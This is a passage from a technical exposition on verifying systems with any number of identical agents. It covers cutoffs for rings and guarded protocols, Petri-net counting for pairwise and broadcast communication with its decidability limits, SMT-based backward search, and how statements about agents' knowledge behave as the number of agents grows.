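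The reason is that the processes a formula doesn't mention affect the others only by delaying the token. If a stretch of fifty such processes lies between two mentioned ones, the token enters it, stays for a while and comes out at the other end. A single process would have the same effect, since the extra steps make no difference to a formula without X. A ring with k mentioned processes has at most k such stretches, so 2k processes are enough. Formulas about a process and its next neighbour leave only one stretch, so 3 processes are enough. Adding any third process to the formula leaves at most two stretches, so 5 are enough.

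Other networks have different cutoffs. If every process can pass the token to every other, one process can stand for all those that the formula doesn't mention, and the cutoff is k + 1. It is also k + 1 for stars, in which all processes are linked to a central one. For a two-way ring, the cutoff is 2k if processes can't choose the direction. As described earlier, letting them choose it for both sending and receiving makes the problem undecidable.

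These cutoffs assume a formula that begins only with "for all". An earlier paper had claimed that 2k also works for rings when the formula contains "there is", but Aminof and colleagues found a counterexample. Their formula states that there are two processes such that every process is one of them or next to one of them. This is true in a ring of six, where two opposite processes and their neighbours make up the whole ring, but false in a ring of seven, because two processes and their neighbours total at most six. The formula has three variables, so a cutoff of 2k would wrongly allow us to stop checking at six. For stars and fully connected networks, k + 1 still works with such formulas.

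In less regular networks, a formula can count processes even without X. Clarke and colleagues described a family of networks in which, for every number c, some formula with just two variables is true exactly when the network has at most c processes. The formula nests statements about paths c levels deep. Aminof and colleagues showed that limiting this depth restores a cutoff for every family of networks. In their 2017 paper, they also proved that an algorithm can compute the cutoff for networks that grow by repeating a construction step, as rings and stars do.

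All this changes if the token carries a value. Suppose the value is 0 or 1 and each process stores one bit, initially 0. A process that receives a 1 flips its bit and passes on the bit's old value. A process that receives a 0 passes on a 0. This is binary addition with a carry. If a 1 enters a stretch of processes in every round, a stretch of one sends out a 1 every second round, and a stretch of ten does so every 1,024th round, so one process can no longer stand for ten. The ring is now a memory whose size grows with n, which makes an undecidable ring like Suzuki's possible.

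Cutoffs remain valid when the token carries a value, as long as the processes can't use the value to send messages. According to Aminof and colleagues, this holds if a process that has the token can always go on to send it with any of the values, and a process that doesn't have it can always go on to receive it with any of them. A process may even change its state according to the direction the token came from, as long as it can't refuse the token because of that direction. Cutoffs also exist for some rings whose token can change its value only a limited number of times, but these cutoffs grow with the size of the process template.

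### Agents that watch one another

In a *guarded system*, whether an agent can move may depend on the states of the other agents, but agents pass nothing to one another. Emerson and Kahlon studied two kinds of condition, or guard. A *disjunctive* guard allows a move if at least one other agent is in one of the listed states. A *conjunctive* guard allows a move only if all the other agents are in listed states. Only one agent moves at a time, and every conjunctive guard must list the initial state, so that an agent that hasn't started can't block the others.

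Their example of the second kind has three states: N (not interested), T (trying) and C (in the critical section). An agent can always go from N to T and from C to N, but it can go from T to C only if all other agents are in N or T. By their results, a system of two agents is enough to check that no two agents are ever in C together, and a system of four is enough to check that every agent in T eventually reaches C. The first property holds and the second fails.

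With conjunctive guards, removing an agent can't make a true guard false, and neither can adding one that stays in its initial state. We can therefore keep only the agents that the formula mentions, plus one more that keeps moving in case the others stop.

Disjunctive guards need more agents, because removing one may leave a required state empty. Emerson and Kahlon solve this by *flooding*. Given a path of a large system, the small system keeps the environment and agent 1 unchanged. For each state that any agent occupies on the path, it also has one agent that takes the first visitor's route there and then stays. Whenever a state is occupied in the large system, it is then also occupied in the small one, so all the necessary moves remain possible. For a template with b states and a formula with one variable, this takes b + 2 agents, including one that keeps moving. Aminof and colleagues proved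 in a 2017 paper that no smaller number works for all templates with b states.

These cutoffs are of little use for liveness properties. The mutual exclusion example doesn't guarantee that every agent gets in, simply because the model allows one agent never to get a turn. It is more sensible to check whether an agent gets in if all agents keep moving, but the flooding construction can't be used to check this because most of its agents stop for ever. Außerlechner and colleagues changed the construction so that agents leave a state once no guard needs it any more, and take turns in the states that must stay occupied. They also gave cutoffs for deadlocks, in which one or more agents can never move again.

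| Question (b states in the template, k variables) | Disjunctive guards | Conjunctive guards |
|---|---|---|
| Formula without X | b + k + 1 | k + 1 |
| The same, if all agents keep moving | 2b + k − 1 | k + 1 |
| Deadlocks | 2b − 1 | 2b − 2 |

With conjunctive guards, the second row requires that agents keep returning to their initial state. The third requires that each guard rule out only one state and, if the scheduling must be fair, that agents also keep returning to their initial state.

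Jacobs and Sakr (2017), in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, noticed that many states never appear in a guard and so can't influence other agents. For disjunctive guards, they replaced b in the first cutoff with the number of different guards. For a formula with one variable, a template with 50 states and three guards then needs 5 agents instead of 52. This is consistent with the proofs that the older cutoffs are the smallest possible, because those proofs cover all templates with a given number of states, whatever their guards.

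Jacobs and Sakr applied their results to agents that read and write shared data. An agent may read if no other agent is writing, and may write if no other agent is reading or writing. The template has five states and two guards, which gives a cutoff of five, so checking five agents is enough to determine whether an agent can get stuck forever in a larger system. A writer can get stuck if readers come and go so that at least one is always reading. Jacobs and Sakr repaired the template by preventing new readers from queueing while a writer is waiting, which adds a third guard and raises the cutoff to seven.

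Some templates need larger cutoffs. When a conjunctive guard rules out several states, other agents may have to take turns to keep one agent stuck. Jacobs and Sakr describe a template in which this is possible with nine agents but not with eight, and larger versions that need 13 and 19. A cutoff for this kind of deadlock must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of states, and the number of guards does not limit it.

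Even a small cutoff can leave a very large system to check, since the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of agents. With a ten-state disjunctive template and a five-state controller, the cutoff of 12 gives a system of up to 5 × 10¹² states. Aminof and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single automaton can describe everything one agent may do in systems of all sizes. Its size is proportional to a² × 2ᵇ, where a is the number of controller states and b is the number of template states. In this example that is about 25,600, up to a constant factor.

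Without a controller, an even quicker method works for disjunctive guards and formulas about all paths. Emerson and Kahlon mark the initial state, then repeatedly mark every state that an agent can reach from a marked state by a move whose guard is empty or lists a marked state, until there are no more to mark. They delete the unmarked states and the moves that can never happen, then drop the remaining guards. For a formula with one variable, checking a single agent is then enough. This works because a large enough system can first place an agent in every marked state, after which the dropped guards would always be true. The time required grows only with the square of the template's size.

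In *Model Checking Guarded Protocols* (2003), Emerson and Kahlon proved that the problem is undecidable for systems with both conjunctive and disjunctive guards, even if formulas can't use X. A conjunctive guard can test for zero by requiring all other agents to be outside state A, and a disjunctive guard lets a controller wait until some agent has moved. Together, these are enough to simulate a counter machine. Emerson and Kahlon also proved the problem undecidable for conjunctive guards alone if formulas may use X. Without X, checking k + 1 agents is enough for these systems.

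## Counting agents that meet in pairs or broadcast

In a guarded system, agents can check one another's states but never act together. In the train tunnel, however, a train and the controller have to perform *enter* as one step. For systems like this, we can replace the list of agents with the number of agents in each state. How much an algorithm can then decide depends mainly on whether a joint step involves two agents or all of them.

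### From a list of agents to a list of numbers

Suppose ten trains are using the tunnel and the light is red.

| Train | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | W | A | W | T | A | A | W | W | A | W |

All the trains run the same template, so what can happen next doesn't depend on which five of them are waiting. Knowing that five are in W, one is in T and four are in A is enough. Replacing the list with these numbers is *exact counter abstraction*. It merges the 1,260 global states of ten trains that have these counts into one. S(10) has 6,144 reachable global states but only 21 reachable combinations of counts and light. In general, S(n) has 2n + 1 such combinations, so S(60) has 121, compared with about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ reachable global states.

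If we also write the light as two numbers, one of them 1 and the other 0 at any time, each action now adds a fixed amount to each number.

| Action | W | T | A | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| exit | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| approach | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

An action is possible if it makes no number negative. The ten trains above are in the state (5, 1, 4, 0, 1). From there, *exit* leads to (5, 0, 5, 1, 0) and *approach* leads to (6, 1, 3, 0, 1). *Enter* is impossible because it would subtract 1 from the green count, which is already 0.

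This is a *Petri net*, which consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. The net for the tunnel has five places. For n trains, we start with n tokens in W and one in Green. The places and transitions are the same for every n, so one finite net describes all the instances.

Sometimes arithmetic alone can verify a property. Every action in the table changes T and Red by the same amount, and both start at 0, so they are always equal. Green and Red always add up to 1, so T can never exceed 1, however many trains there are. A computer can find equations like these by linear algebra, so it can prove this system safe without human help.

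Counting agents doesn't record which agent is which, and this is a problem if the formula is about a particular train. German and Sistla, in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes*, solve it by merging that train with the controller. The new controller's state is a pair, such as "train 1 waiting, light green", and the net counts only the other trains. If the formula is about two trains, we can merge both with the controller.

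### Meetings in pairs

In German and Sistla's 1992 model, an agent either moves by itself or meets one other process. In a meeting, called a *pairwise rendezvous*, one process offers an action and the other offers its counterpart. Both then change state, and no other process does. The basic tunnel uses pairwise rendezvous, since *enter* and *exit* are meetings between a train and the controller.

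A meeting requires two agents to be present, but no step can require an agent to be absent. S(n + 1) can do anything S(n) can, because the extra agent can wait in its initial state. The system therefore cannot test whether a counter is zero, so the simulation of a two-counter machine fails. A safety violation means reaching *at least* a given number of tokens in certain places, for example two in T. Deciding whether a Petri net can reach such a state is the coverability problem, which is decidable.

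German and Sistla's algorithm goes beyond safety and decides whether every path of the controller, or of a single agent, satisfies a formula about the order of events along the path. The number of agents in an instance is fixed, so only finitely many counts are possible, and an infinite path must repeat one of them. If there is a violation, there is also one that consists of a finite path followed by a loop. They prove that the shortest such path is no longer than a bound computable from the template, the controller and the formula. Each step moves at most two agents, and we can delete those that never move, so the bound also gives a cutoff.

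The cutoff is too large to use directly, because it grows doubly exponentially with the size of the template. A function that grows this way, 2 to the power 2ᵇ, is about 4.3 billion for b = 5 and has 309 digits for b = 10. The algorithm doesn't build instances of that size, but it still needs exponential memory in the worst case. Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that no algorithm for Petri nets can avoid this, even for coverability.

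Without a controller, the problem takes only polynomial time to solve. If one group of agents can bring someone into state q, a second group of the same size can do the same beside it, and a hundred groups can bring a hundred agents there. We can therefore ignore how many agents are in each state and mark states step by step, as Emerson and Kahlon do for disjunctive guards, except that a move may now require a partner in a marked state. The marked states are exactly those an agent can reach in some instance. With a controller this reasoning fails, because two groups of trains would need two controllers, and two green lights would let two trains into the tunnel.

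Identical agents that meet only in pairs therefore cannot guarantee mutual exclusion. If one agent can enter the critical state in some instance, two can occupy it at the same time in a larger instance.

Liveness without a controller also takes polynomial time, for formulas about one agent that don't use X. In a simplified version of one of German and Sistla's examples, each producer sends one message and then stops, while a consumer prints a line for each message it receives. With a hundred producers the consumer can print a hundred lines, but it can't print for ever, however many producers there are. When a stretch of a path repeats, as many agents must enter each state as leave it during that stretch, and there must be as many sends as receipts. A producer leaves its starting state when it sends and never returns, so no producer can send during such a stretch, and the consumer prints nothing.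 These balance conditions are linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

### A zero test by other means

German and Sistla also considered *fair* paths, on which every process that is able to move infinitely often does so. Fairness can be a reasonable assumption, but it brings back part of the zero test. Suppose the controller can stay in some state for ever, but leaves it for good if it meets an agent from A. On a fair path, it can stay there for ever only if A is empty. The problem remains decidable because this test works only at the end of a run, whereas a counter machine needs to test for zero repeatedly.

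Verification becomes much harder, though, when we consider fair paths or ask whether a system can reach a deadlock, in which no agent can move. Both require us to decide whether a Petri net can reach *exactly* given numbers of tokens. The exact difficulty of this reachability problem was unknown in 1992. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2025) report in *Wait-Only Broadcast Protocols Are Easier to Verify* that it is now known to be Ackermann-complete, which means that the resources needed in the worst case grow like the Ackermann function. With both arguments equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the function's values are 1, 3, 7 and 61, and the next value has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

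A formula can also supply the test for zero that the system lacks. German and Sistla proved that verification with a controller is undecidable when formulas can refer to all agents at any point along a path. Such a formula can require that the machine never halt on any run where the controller took each "A is 0" branch only when no agent was in A. An indexed formula with all its variables at the front, under "for all", cannot express this condition on agents other than those its variables name.

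### Broadcasts

In 1998 Emerson and Namjoshi introduced *broadcast protocols*, in which an agent can also send a message to all the others at once, and every agent that can react to it must do so. Delzanno's *A Unified View of Parameterized Verification of Abstract Models of Broadcast Communication* gives cache consistency as a typical use. Before changing some data, a processor can signal all the others to discard their copies.

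A broadcast can move all the agents in one state to another in one step, however many there are. An ordinary Petri net can't do this, because each of its transitions moves a fixed number of tokens.

An example template has the states free (F), blocked (B) and critical (C). All agents start in F, and there is no controller.

- *Enter*: an agent in F broadcasts and goes to C, and all other agents in F go to B.
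- *Leave*: an agent in C broadcasts and goes to F, and all agents in B go to F.

With counts in the order (F, B, C), ten agents go from (10, 0, 0) to (0, 9, 1) and back. Two agents are never in C at once, so broadcasting gives identical agents the mutual exclusion they can't achieve by meeting in pairs.

### Searching backwards from the bad states

Esparza, Finkel and Mayr proved in *On the Verification of Broadcast Protocols* (1999) that safety is decidable for broadcast protocols. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states to find all states from which the system can reach one of them. If it finds an initial state, the system is unsafe.

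Because n is unknown, there are infinitely many bad states, but a short list describes them. In the example, a state is bad if at least two agents are in C. Adding agents to a bad state never makes it good, so the set of bad states is *upward closed*, and we can describe it by its smallest member, (0, 0, 2).

The set of states that can reach a bad state in one step is also upward closed. Such a state can still take the same step, broadcast or not, if agents are added to it. The result has at least as many agents in each place as the original bad state, so it is bad too. A finite list of smallest members therefore describes this set as well.

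The search starts from (0, 0, 2), which represents two or more agents in C. *Enter* leads there only from a state with at least one agent in C and one in F, which gives the new vector (1, 0, 1). *Leave* removes an agent from C, so three would have to be there beforehand, and (0, 0, 2) already covers that. The search then turns to states that lead to (1, 0, 1) or more. *Enter* leaves nobody in F, so it can't be the last step. *Leave* would need two agents in C beforehand, which (0, 0, 2) also covers. The search therefore stops with (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 1). Both require an agent in C, but all agents start in F, so the protocol is safe for every number of agents.

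Suppose an engineer adds a timeout that lets a blocked agent return to F by itself. The search then goes differently.

| Round | New smallest vectors (F, B, C) | Step that leads towards the bad states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 2) | already bad |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | enter |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | timeout |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) | enter |

The vector (2, 0, 0) describes two agents in their initial state. Read upwards, the table shows the failure, in which one agent enters, then the blocked agent times out and enters too. Since the set is upward closed, every instance with two or more agents can fail in the same way.

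The search can't go on finding new vectors for ever, because of Dickson's lemma. The lemma says that any infinite sequence of equal-length vectors of non-negative whole numbers contains a vector that is at least as large in every position as some earlier one. An ordering with this property is called a *well-quasi-ordering*. To prove the lemma, choose an infinite subsequence in which the first number never falls, then an infinite subsequence of that in which the second never falls, and so on through the positions. The search discards any vector that is at least as large in every position as an earlier one, so it can keep only finitely many.

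The lemma doesn't limit how long this takes. After (3, 5), the search might find (2, 1000), then (2, 999), and continue down to (2, 0) before finding (1, 1000000). According to Guillou and colleagues, safety for broadcast protocols is Ackermann-complete, so no algorithm does fundamentally better in the worst case.

Esparza and colleagues showed that the forward search Emerson and Namjoshi had proposed may run for ever, while backward search always stops. Abdulla, Čerāns, Jonsson and Tsay had described the backward search in 1996 for a wider class of systems. Delzanno, Esparza and Podelski (1999), in *Constraint-based Analysis of Broadcast Protocols*, developed an optimised algorithm for checking safety.

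### Why broadcasts make liveness undecidable

Broadcasts can't test for zero, but they can ensure that a wrong guess removes agents from the system. Suppose a controller simulates a two-counter machine, using the numbers of agents in states A and B as the counters. Whenever it takes the branch for "A is 0", it also broadcasts a message that sends every agent in A to a dead state. This changes nothing if A was empty, but otherwise the system permanently loses at least one agent.

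One wrong guess may be enough to reach the program's halting line, so a safety property can't distinguish correct runs from faulty ones. But each wrong guess uses up an agent, so in an infinite run of S(n) the controller can guess wrongly at most n times, and the run is correct from some point on.

*Lossy Counter Machines* (Mayr, 1998) used this idea to prove undecidability for machines whose counters may lose part of their contents at any time. Adapting the argument to agents requires two changes to the program. After every step, one more agent moves from the reserve to a state that serves as a clock. When the program halts, a broadcast returns all agents in A, B and the clock to the reserve, and the program restarts.

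If the program halts, a large enough instance can repeat the computation for ever. Conversely, suppose some instance has an infinite run. The clock would exhaust the reserve if the program didn't keep restarting, so it restarts infinitely often. After the last wrong guess there is a complete, correct computation between two restarts, which means that the program really does halt. So some instance has an infinite run exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that. (Standing still doesn't count as running here.)

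The construction doesn't need a separate controller at the start, because the first agent to broadcast can become the controller and its message can send all the others to the reserve. Esparza and colleagues therefore found that no algorithm can decide whether a given broadcast protocol has an infinite run.

The undecidability depends on the number of agents being unknown, since for any given n we could search the finite system. It also depends on the broadcasts. Mayr points out that one can decide in polynomial time whether an ordinary Petri net has an infinite run from some starting position, using the same kind of linear equations as for the producers and consumers. The question becomes undecidable once transitions can move the entire contents of a place.

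Guillou and colleagues proved that it is also undecidable whether all agents can be in a given state at the same time. They then studied *wait-only* protocols, in which no state allows an agent both to send and to receive. Threads in Java behave like this when they sleep until another thread wakes them. Agents waiting in the same state can then follow the same route to their next active state, which reduces the need to count them exactly. In these protocols, polynomial memory is enough to decide safety, and exponential memory is enough to decide whether some agent can repeat a given broadcast for ever. The protocol with F, B and C isn't wait-only, because an agent in F can both send and receive *enter*.

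Unreliable messages can also make verification easier. Guillou and colleagues note that liveness is decidable in polynomial time if any agent may miss any broadcast. By contrast, Bertrand, Fournier and Sangnier (2015) explain in *Local strategies in broadcast networks* that if the network's links are fixed but unknown and a broadcast reaches only the sender's neighbours, it is undecidable whether any agent can reach a given state.

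### The same search with a logic solver

Writing a realistic multi-agent system as a vector of counts is tedious, since each agent may have several variables. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) runs the backward search on formulas instead. For example, the vector (1, 0, 1) becomes "there are two different agents, one in F and one in C". An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks whether each new formula adds any states and whether it includes an initial state.

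The input may contain several agent templates and one environment. Agents can act alone or together with the environment, and the condition for an action can refer to other agents' variables and to background facts that are fixed but unknown in advance. In the main example, robots attack a position through one of two waypoints, and snow may block some of the roads. A "safe" answer covers every number of robots and every pattern of snow.

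Felli and colleagues distinguish two ways of running such a system. Under *interleaved* rules, an agent may sit out a joint action, provided at least one agent takes part. Any answer the search gives under these rules is correct, and it finds any violation that exists, but it may run forever on a safe system. It always stops if the conditions and the bad states are *local*, meaning that they may compare an agent's variable with a constant, such as "robot 1 is at waypoint A", but not with another agent's variable. A local formula constrains each of several agents separately, so it works much like a vector of counts.

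Under *concurrent* rules, every agent that can take part must do so. The encoding collects the agents' choices one at a time and then has to check that none is left, which is a zero test. The model checker handles this by letting agents drop out of the run. A "safe" answer is still reliable, but an "unsafe" one may come from a *spurious path*, which no real instance has.

The choice of rules can change the correct answer. In the robot example, a cannon defends the position by blocking one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and firing at the other. The defence works if the rules require every robot at the second waypoint to be hit, but if some can be missed, two robots are enough to get through. An engineer has to decide which rule matches the actual cannon.

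Felli and colleagues built SAFE, an interface to the model checker MCMT, to run their experiments. On a 2015 laptop, SAFE took 2.7 seconds to find that the robots can reach their target when the cannon follows no particular plan. For the version with priority and ordinary trains, it took 6.7 seconds to prove that two trains are never in the tunnel together. Under the interleaved rules, a waiting priority train may not take part in the handover to the ordinary trains, so the handover no longer works as a zero test. The proof still holds because this only adds behaviour, and the tunnel is safe even then.

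These running times depend on the number of templates, not the number of agents. With four templates for ordinary trains, the proof took 58 seconds. With six, the description of the bad states needed 27 alternatives, more than the nine MCMT accepts. The robot example needed more than 800,000 calls to the solver with three templates and about four million with four. At the time, SAFE handled only interleaved systems, and the method covers only safety.

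The table compares the patterns of communication. "Liveness" refers to what a single agent or the controller does along a path.

| Communication | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, identical agents only | Polynomial time: any reachable state can hold any number of agents | Polynomial time without X: linear equations show which moves can repeat for ever |
| Pairs, with a controller | Decidable with exponential memory: no step requires an agent to be absent | Decidable with exponential memory: a violation needs only a path of bounded length and a loop. With fairness, Ackermann-complete: fairness allows a zero test at the end of a run |
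| Broadcasts to everyone | Decidable, Ackermann-complete: the bad states are upward closed, so the backward search stops | Undecidable: an infinite run can contain only finitely many false zero tests |
| Broadcasts, wait-only | Decidable with polynomial memory: agents waiting in the same state can move together | Decidable with exponential memory for repeated broadcasts, for the same reason |
| Broadcasts to neighbours in an unknown network | Undecidable: the links can arrange agents into a memory | Undecidable: an agent that reaches the given state could broadcast from it for ever |
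| Single moves with a controller, and joint actions that any agent can block | Undecidable: blocking is a zero test | Undecidable, for the same reason |

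## What statements about knowledge add

The methods for counting agents deal only with what happens over time, but designers also want to verify what the agents know. The difficulty this adds depends mostly on how much the agents remember.

### Knowledge without memory

Under the basic definition, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state, so past events matter only as far as that state records them. According to *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024), adding this kind of knowledge to the usual temporal logics leaves model checking for a single finite system in the same complexity class. A limited memory can be modelled by giving the agent more local states. For example, a robot that remembers its last three positions on a track with eight positions needs up to 8³ = 512 states.

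Some knowledge formulas add nothing to temporal ones. If pᵢ depends only on agent i's local state, then AG(pᵢ → Kᵢq) holds exactly when AG(pᵢ → q) does. The first formula implies the second because whatever an agent knows is true. For the other direction, suppose q holds in every reachable state where pᵢ does. If pᵢ holds in a reachable state, it also holds in every reachable state that looks the same to agent i. So q holds in all of those states, which means agent i knows q. Requiring a halted robot to know that the others are in the goal region is therefore the same as requiring them to be there whenever it has halted.

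Statements about knowledge add more when the condition concerns another agent. In an example from Kouvaros, robots search for food, and AG(fⱼ → Kᵢfⱼ) means that once some robot has found source j, every robot i knows it. No single path can refute this formula. A counterexample is a pair of reachable states that look the same to robot i, only one of which comes after the discovery.

But if K applies only to facts about local states, whether such a formula is true depends only on which combinations of local states the agents it mentions can be in at the same time. When agents meet in pairs or broadcast, a larger instance can do everything a smaller one can, so the set of possible combinations can only grow with n. We can use the backward search to find every combination that occurs at some size, then check S(2), S(3) and so on until one instance has them all. From that size on, whether the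 formula is true can't change. In the basic tunnel, two trains can be in any combination of states except both in the tunnel, and all eight of these combinations already occur in S(2). So what one train knows about another's state is the same for any number of trains.

### When one more agent changes what the others know

In Kouvaros's synchronous model, all agents act at once, and each can see which actions occurred but not who performed them. Suppose voters each vote yes or no, then record their own vote and the set of votes cast, which is {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}.

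If the result is unanimous, every voter knows every vote. If it is mixed, a voter who voted yes is in one of the following positions.

| Number of voters | Possible votes of the others | What the voter knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | The other voted no |
| 3 | yes and no, no and yes, or no and no | At least one of the others voted no, but not which |
| 20 | 524,287 combinations | At least one of the others voted no, but not which |

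The formula "for all distinct i and j, if i voted yes and the result is mixed, i knows that j voted no" is therefore true in S(2) and false in every larger system. Similarly, "i knows that j or k voted no" is true in S(3) and false from S(4) on. Checking as many agents as the formula has variables was enough for agents with no controller, but it gives the wrong answer here.

### Carrying knowledge from one size to another

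A cutoff proof usually compares a large instance with a small one using a *simulation*, a relation showing that one system can match every behaviour of another. If a formula has m variables, we need to consider only what happens to agents 1 to m. Kouvaros says that S(n′) simulates S(n) if some relation between their global states links the initial states and satisfies three conditions whenever it links a state g in S(n) to a state g′ in S(n′).

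1. *Labels*: agents 1 to m have the same labels in g and g′. A label is a basic fact that formulas can mention, such as "in the tunnel".
2. *Knowledge*: if a state h looks the same as g to one of these agents, then h has a link to some state h′ that looks the same as g′ to that agent.
3. *Paths*: every path from g has a matching path from g′, apart from differences in how long each stage lasts.

If S(n′) simulates S(n), every formula of the usual language (without X or E, and with "not" only before basic facts) that is true in S(n′) is also true in S(n).

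In Proposition 3.1, Kouvaros states that the knowledge condition follows from the other two, so a simulation found for temporal formulas also works for formulas about knowledge. The proof starts with a state h that looks the same as g to agent 1. Since h is reachable, it lies on some path from the initial state of S(n). The initial states are linked, so S(n′) has a matching path from its own initial state, containing a state h′ linked to h. Agent 1 has the same labels in h and h′, and from this Kouvaros concludes that it has the same local state in both. The same reasoning applies to g and g′. Since agent 1's local state is the same in g and h, it is the same in g′ and h′, as the knowledge condition requires.

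Equal labels imply equal local states only under an assumption that the definitions don't include. The definitions allow any assignment of labels to template states, so two different local states may have the same labels.

This can go wrong in an asynchronous version of the vote. The voters vote one at a time, and the environment then announces the set of votes in a joint action that nobody can perform before voting. The labels show how an agent voted and whether it has heard the result, but not what the result was. One relation links a state of S(3) to a state of S(2) whenever voters 1 and 2 have the same labels in both. It meets the conditions on labels and paths, because the two voters in S(2) can match every path of S(3) by voting the same way and waiting as long as necessary for the announcement. But the formula "if i has heard the result and voted yes, and j voted no, then i knows that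 j voted no" is true only in S(2). It is false in S(3) when voter 3 votes yes, because voter 1 can't tell which of the others voted no.

Giving each template state its own label closes the gap. The relation is then no longer a simulation, because voters 1 and 2 can both vote yes in S(3) and learn that the result is mixed, which can't happen in S(2). The cutoff proof for agents with no controller has no such gap, because agents 1 and 2 go through exactly the same local states in both systems. In general, though, the repair means keeping differences between local states that the formula doesn't mention. One may ignore these differences for temporal formulas, but they can affect what an agent knows.

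### Formulas outside the usual language

Privacy and anonymity require that an agent does *not* know something, which the usual language can't express. The formula ¬KᵢNⱼ, "i doesn't know that j voted no", requires a reachable state that looks the same to i but in which j did not vote no. A simulation of S(n) by S(2) shows that S(2) can match whatever happens in S(n), but not that S(n) contains every alternative in S(2). If a single relation matches two systems step by step in both directions, they satisfy the same formulas, but such a relation is much harder to establish.

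In the example, the statement "no voter who sees a mixed result knows another's vote" is false in S(2) but true in every larger system, so a designer should ask whether it holds for every n ≥ 3.

Some privacy properties are nevertheless easy to verify. Listing the possible combinations of local states also works for formulas such as AG(Wᵢ → ¬Kᵢ¬Tⱼ), which means that train i, while waiting, never knows that train j is outside the tunnel. The formula is true in S(2), which already has all the combinations, so it is true for every number of trains.

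Indexed formulas can't directly express "at every moment some agent knows q" either. Allowing "there is an agent" at the front would not help, since the same agent would then have to know q at every moment.

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose train 1 is in the tunnel and train 2 is waiting. Both know that train 2 is outside. But train 2 can't rule out that train 1 is waiting too, in which case train 1 wouldn't know where train 2 is. So train 2 doesn't know that train 1 knows, and the fact is not common knowledge.

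*Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) proves that no formula made from ordinary knowledge operators can express common knowledge, even for two agents. The proof uses a long chain of states in which agent 1 can't tell some neighbouring pairs apart and agent 2 can't tell the remaining pairs apart. If a fact is false only at the far end, it isn't common knowledge anywhere in the chain. But the value of a formula with five nested knowledge operators depends only on states at most five steps away, so far from that end it is the same as if the fact were true everywhere.

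One could add an operator for the common knowledge of a fixed group, such as agents i and j. Simulations that satisfy all three conditions would preserve it, because they match every step in a chain of states where i or j can't distinguish each state from the next. For common knowledge among *all* agents, the group grows with n, so a chain in S(20) may include a step that depends on what agent 17 can't distinguish, although S(2) has no such agent.

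### Agents that do not know how many they are

The definition of knowledge compares only states of the same instance S(n), so it in effect assumes that the agents know n. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* states the general assumption that the model is common knowledge among the agents. In S(2), a voter can work out the other's vote only because it knows there are just two voters.

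If agents don't know n, we can require that an agent knows a fact only if the fact holds in every reachable state, across *all* instances, where the agent has the same local state. Under this requirement, a voter in S(2) who voted yes and sees a mixed result no longer knows the other voter's vote, because the same record could also come from a vote among three.

Agents that don't know n have more possibilities to rule out, so they know nothing about local states that they wouldn't know if told n. If a tool has shown under the usual definition that an agent can't learn another's vote, the result also holds for these agents, but a proof that an agent does know something may not.

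It does carry over if the condition concerns only the agent's own state. Suppose a tool has verified AG(pᵢ → Kᵢq) for every n. Then q is true whenever pᵢ is, in systems of any size, so agent i can rely on q without knowing n. A train in the tunnel knows that every other train is outside, even if it doesn't know how many there are.

The formula about food sources is less robust. Suppose each robot has a lamp that turns on when someone finds the source if n is even, and turns off if n is odd. A robot that knows n can tell from its lamp whether someone has found the source, so AG(fⱼ → Kᵢfⱼ) holds for every n, but a robot that doesn't know n learns nothing from the lamp.

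An engineer can model some of this uncertainty without changing the definition. The template gets an extra initial step in which an agent may silently opt out, after which it never blocks the others. The remaining agents in S(n) then don't know how many are active, although they still know that there are at most n. (This covers only a number settled at the start, not agents that join later.)

### Agents that remember everything

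An agent has *perfect recall* if its local state encodes everything that has happened so far from its point of view. As *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* points out, this generally takes an unlimited number of local states, so a finite template can't store the whole history. Researchers instead redefine knowledge so that an agent knows a fact if the fact holds at the end of every history in which the agent would have made the same observations.

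Suppose that in S(2) both trains stand still for one step, then train 1 enters the tunnel and leaves it again. Train 2 is still waiting. Whether train 1 knows that train 2 is outside the tunnel depends on how knowledge is defined.

| Definition | What train 1 has to go on | Does it know? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Away | No: train 2 may have entered since |
| With a clock | Away after three steps | No: train 1 may have entered at once, and train 2 after it |
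| Synchronous perfect recall | Waiting, waiting, tunnel, away | Yes: train 1 has only just left |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | Waiting, tunnel, away | No: train 1 doesn't notice steps that leave its own state unchanged |

*Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, reports a 1999 result by van der Meyden and Shilov on model checking a single finite system with synchronous perfect recall. The problem is decidable for formulas with X, U and ordinary knowledge operators, but becomes undecidable, even with only two agents, when formulas can also include common knowledge. Shilov and Garanina note that the problem is decidable with polynomial memory when formulas can include common knowledge but not U.

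So knowledge can make verification undecidable even when the number of agents is fixed. The memory for the computation comes from the length of the histories, rather than from the number of machines as in Suzuki's rings. A history of m steps can encode m cells of a Turing machine's tape, and a chain of histories can represent the machine's computation step by step. For each consecutive pair of histories in the chain, one of the two agents cannot tell them apart, so common knowledge covers the whole chain. The operator U allows histories of any length, whereas a formula without U covers only a fixed number of future steps, which limits the length of the tape.

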